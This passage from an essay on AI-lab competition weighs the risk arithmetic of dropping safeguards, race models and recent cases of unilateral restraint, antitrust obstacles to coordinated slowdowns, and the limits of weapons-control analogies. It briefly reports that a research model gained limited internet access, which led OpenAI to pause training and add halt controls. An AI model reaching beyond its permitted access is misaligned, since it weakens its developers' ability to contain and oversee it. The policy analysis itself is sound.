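Keeping the safeguards would have to raise the rival's risk from 6% to more than 9.8%, an increase of over 60%. A full pause would have to raise it to about 11.6%, nearly double. These are large effects for one company to have on another. A pause is more likely than safeguards to have an effect that large, because the lab would lose more of its position.

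The margin is much smaller with more rivals. With five careless rivals at 6% risk each, the total risk is 28.1% if the lab keeps its safeguards and 31.0% if it drops them. Dropping them becomes safer if keeping them would raise each rival's risk to just 6.8%, and safer than a full pause if pausing would raise it to 7.2%. An example that made all five rivals slightly more careful would also matter more.

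The assumption that the risks are independent matters as much as the numbers. It is fairly reasonable for accidents, such as a lab losing control of its own model, because each model is another chance for something to go wrong. It is less reasonable for misuse, since a terrorist who needs help with a weapon can use whichever model is least protected, and a second unprotected model may add little risk. If the risks overlap completely, the total is 6% whether or not the lab keeps its safeguards, and even a slight effect on the rival could determine which choice is safer. A company might therefore justify relaxing a filter that a rival's public model has made pointless, but the same reasoning wouldn't justify weaker controls on its own most capable systems.

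If a lab raised its own risk from 2% to 5%, it would still be more protective than its rival, but the total risk would rise from 7.9% to 10.7%, assuming the two risks are independent. That looks like a meaningful increase in overall risk, which OpenAI's clause forbids.

### What race models add

The calculation takes the rival's risk as given. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman tried to explain where such risks come from. Each team in their model has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level.

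A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins safely, but if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − d, which is then also its chance of a safe victory. If the rival stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s. It stays behind as long as

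(1 − e)s ≥ s − d, which gives s ≤ d/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of d/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the safety level is only 0.2, so the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. With the same lead, the safety level rises to 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, and the leader can be completely safe if enmity is 0.2.

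This partly supports Anthropic's first commitment and Alexander's third plan, because a lead gives a company room for caution. But the leader in the model starts with its lead, while a real company has to race for it, which may make its rivals race harder. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this objection to Amodei's strategy in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and points out that Amodei himself says a company can set an example from second place. Judging by the model, lowering enmity can also do as much as a bigger lead. For a company, that might mean sharing profits or safety research so that losing the race matters less.

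Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams to an AI race can make it more dangerous, and so can better information about capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know may be more careful. This is a problem for Appendix A, which depends on information about rivals' capabilities. Evidence about a rival's safeguards might have a different effect, because it can reassure a company that the rival won't exploit its caution.

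Later work puts more weight on how long the race lasts and what the players want. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) models a race over many rounds in which some developers stay safe only while their rivals do. In this model, whether voluntary safety survives depends heavily on how soon someone can win and how likely carelessness is to cause a disaster.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence is closer to a trust dilemma than to a prisoner's dilemma. If winning a reckless race is itself very dangerous, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In terms of the earlier game, breaking the limit against a rival that keeps it might earn 2 points instead of 5. If x is the chance that the rival keeps the limit, keeping it too is at least as good when

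3x ≥ 2x + (1 − x), which gives x ≥ 0.5.

A company that would hold back if it were at least 50% confident that its rival was doing the same doesn't need a threat of punishment, so inspectors could be more useful to it than retaliation. Whether AI companies fit this description depends on how dangerous their leaders think winning would be. Several leaders say it would be very dangerous, but they have kept building.

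### Restraint so far

OpenAI has twice paused training without waiting for its rivals. In August 2026, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company was still one of the leaders afterwards, so a leading company can evidently pause briefly without losing its position. But OpenAI paused to fix failures in its own systems, which it had good reason to do whatever its competitors did.

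The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the improvement. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led a general index of models with downloadable weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

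Moonshot's decision is useful evidence against the claim that Chinese developers will never limit themselves, and its measured downsides were small. The safety benefit may also be small, because a model that scores 81% can still help an attacker, and Moonshot published the weights in November, so others can try to train the missing skills back in.

Anthropic has also accepted some limits unilaterally. In September it committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic won't use any model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, but he isn't imposing that longer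 wait on Anthropic alone.

Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, six 14-day waits would gain 84 days. The estimate is generous in assuming that Anthropic makes no progress during the waits. Still, a short wait gives Anthropic some experience of how such a rule works before a government writes one. The cost to the company appears small, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

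Each of these limits was brief, required little sacrifice or benefited the company itself. They suggest that companies can show more restraint under competition than their arguments imply, but no developer has yet kept a limit long enough to fall behind its competitors.

### The legal risk of agreeing to slow down

By September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had all said that AI development should slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Another is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A joint promise to train smaller models or release them later could look like such an agreement, even if its purpose was safety.

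On 18 September subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The allegation seems hard to prove from public speeches alone, since companies may reach the same view separately. The lawsuit could still make company lawyers wary of allowing more specific discussions with rivals.

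The law mostly leaves a company free to restrain itself, so it favours unilateral restraint, which companies say they can't sustain. A commitment that depends on what competitors do falls between unilateral restraint and an agreement. If Anthropic says it will delay when others do, each company can still decide separately. But the more exactly such a promise specifies what rivals must do, the more it resembles an offer to them. Anthropic's wording is vague enough that this is probably not a serious legal risk, though the vagueness also makes the commitment a weak signal.

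Governments could remove most of the difficulty by imposing the limit themselves or by approving particular kinds of cooperation. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Its point about authority is fair, but companies still have to decide what to do until those rules exist.

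### Where the weapons cases mislead

An AI developer's mistakes would harm its own society, so safeguards protect the side that adopts them, just as realistic weapons testing does. But the protection is incomplete, because a competitor's model could still cause a catastrophe that affects everyone.

An AI company that drops its safeguards to match a careless rival doesn't punish that rival. It takes some of the rival's customers but adds to a danger that everyone shares, whereas an army that answers a gas attack with gas harms the enemy's soldiers. Tit-for-tat does little good unless the penalty falls mainly on the violator. Governments could impose such a penalty by fining a careless developer, and customers could do so by refusing to buy from it.

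Most of the weapons cases also involve two sides, each of which knows who its enemy is. A frontier developer has several rivals in at least two countries, and they differ in how careful they are. It can't reward one for restraint without considering the others, and a newcomer can undo an agreement among all of them.

The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI company may never regain a lost lead. An army that regrets giving up a weapon can usually buy or build it again, and Ukraine returned to anti-personnel mines within a few years of the invasion. But if AI systems greatly speed up the research that produces their successors, a company that pauses for a year might never catch up. The race would then resemble the last round of a repeated game, in which no later punishment can deter a violation. This is the best reason for a company to hesitate before a long pause, but a much weaker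 reason to drop safeguards that delay it by a few days or weeks.
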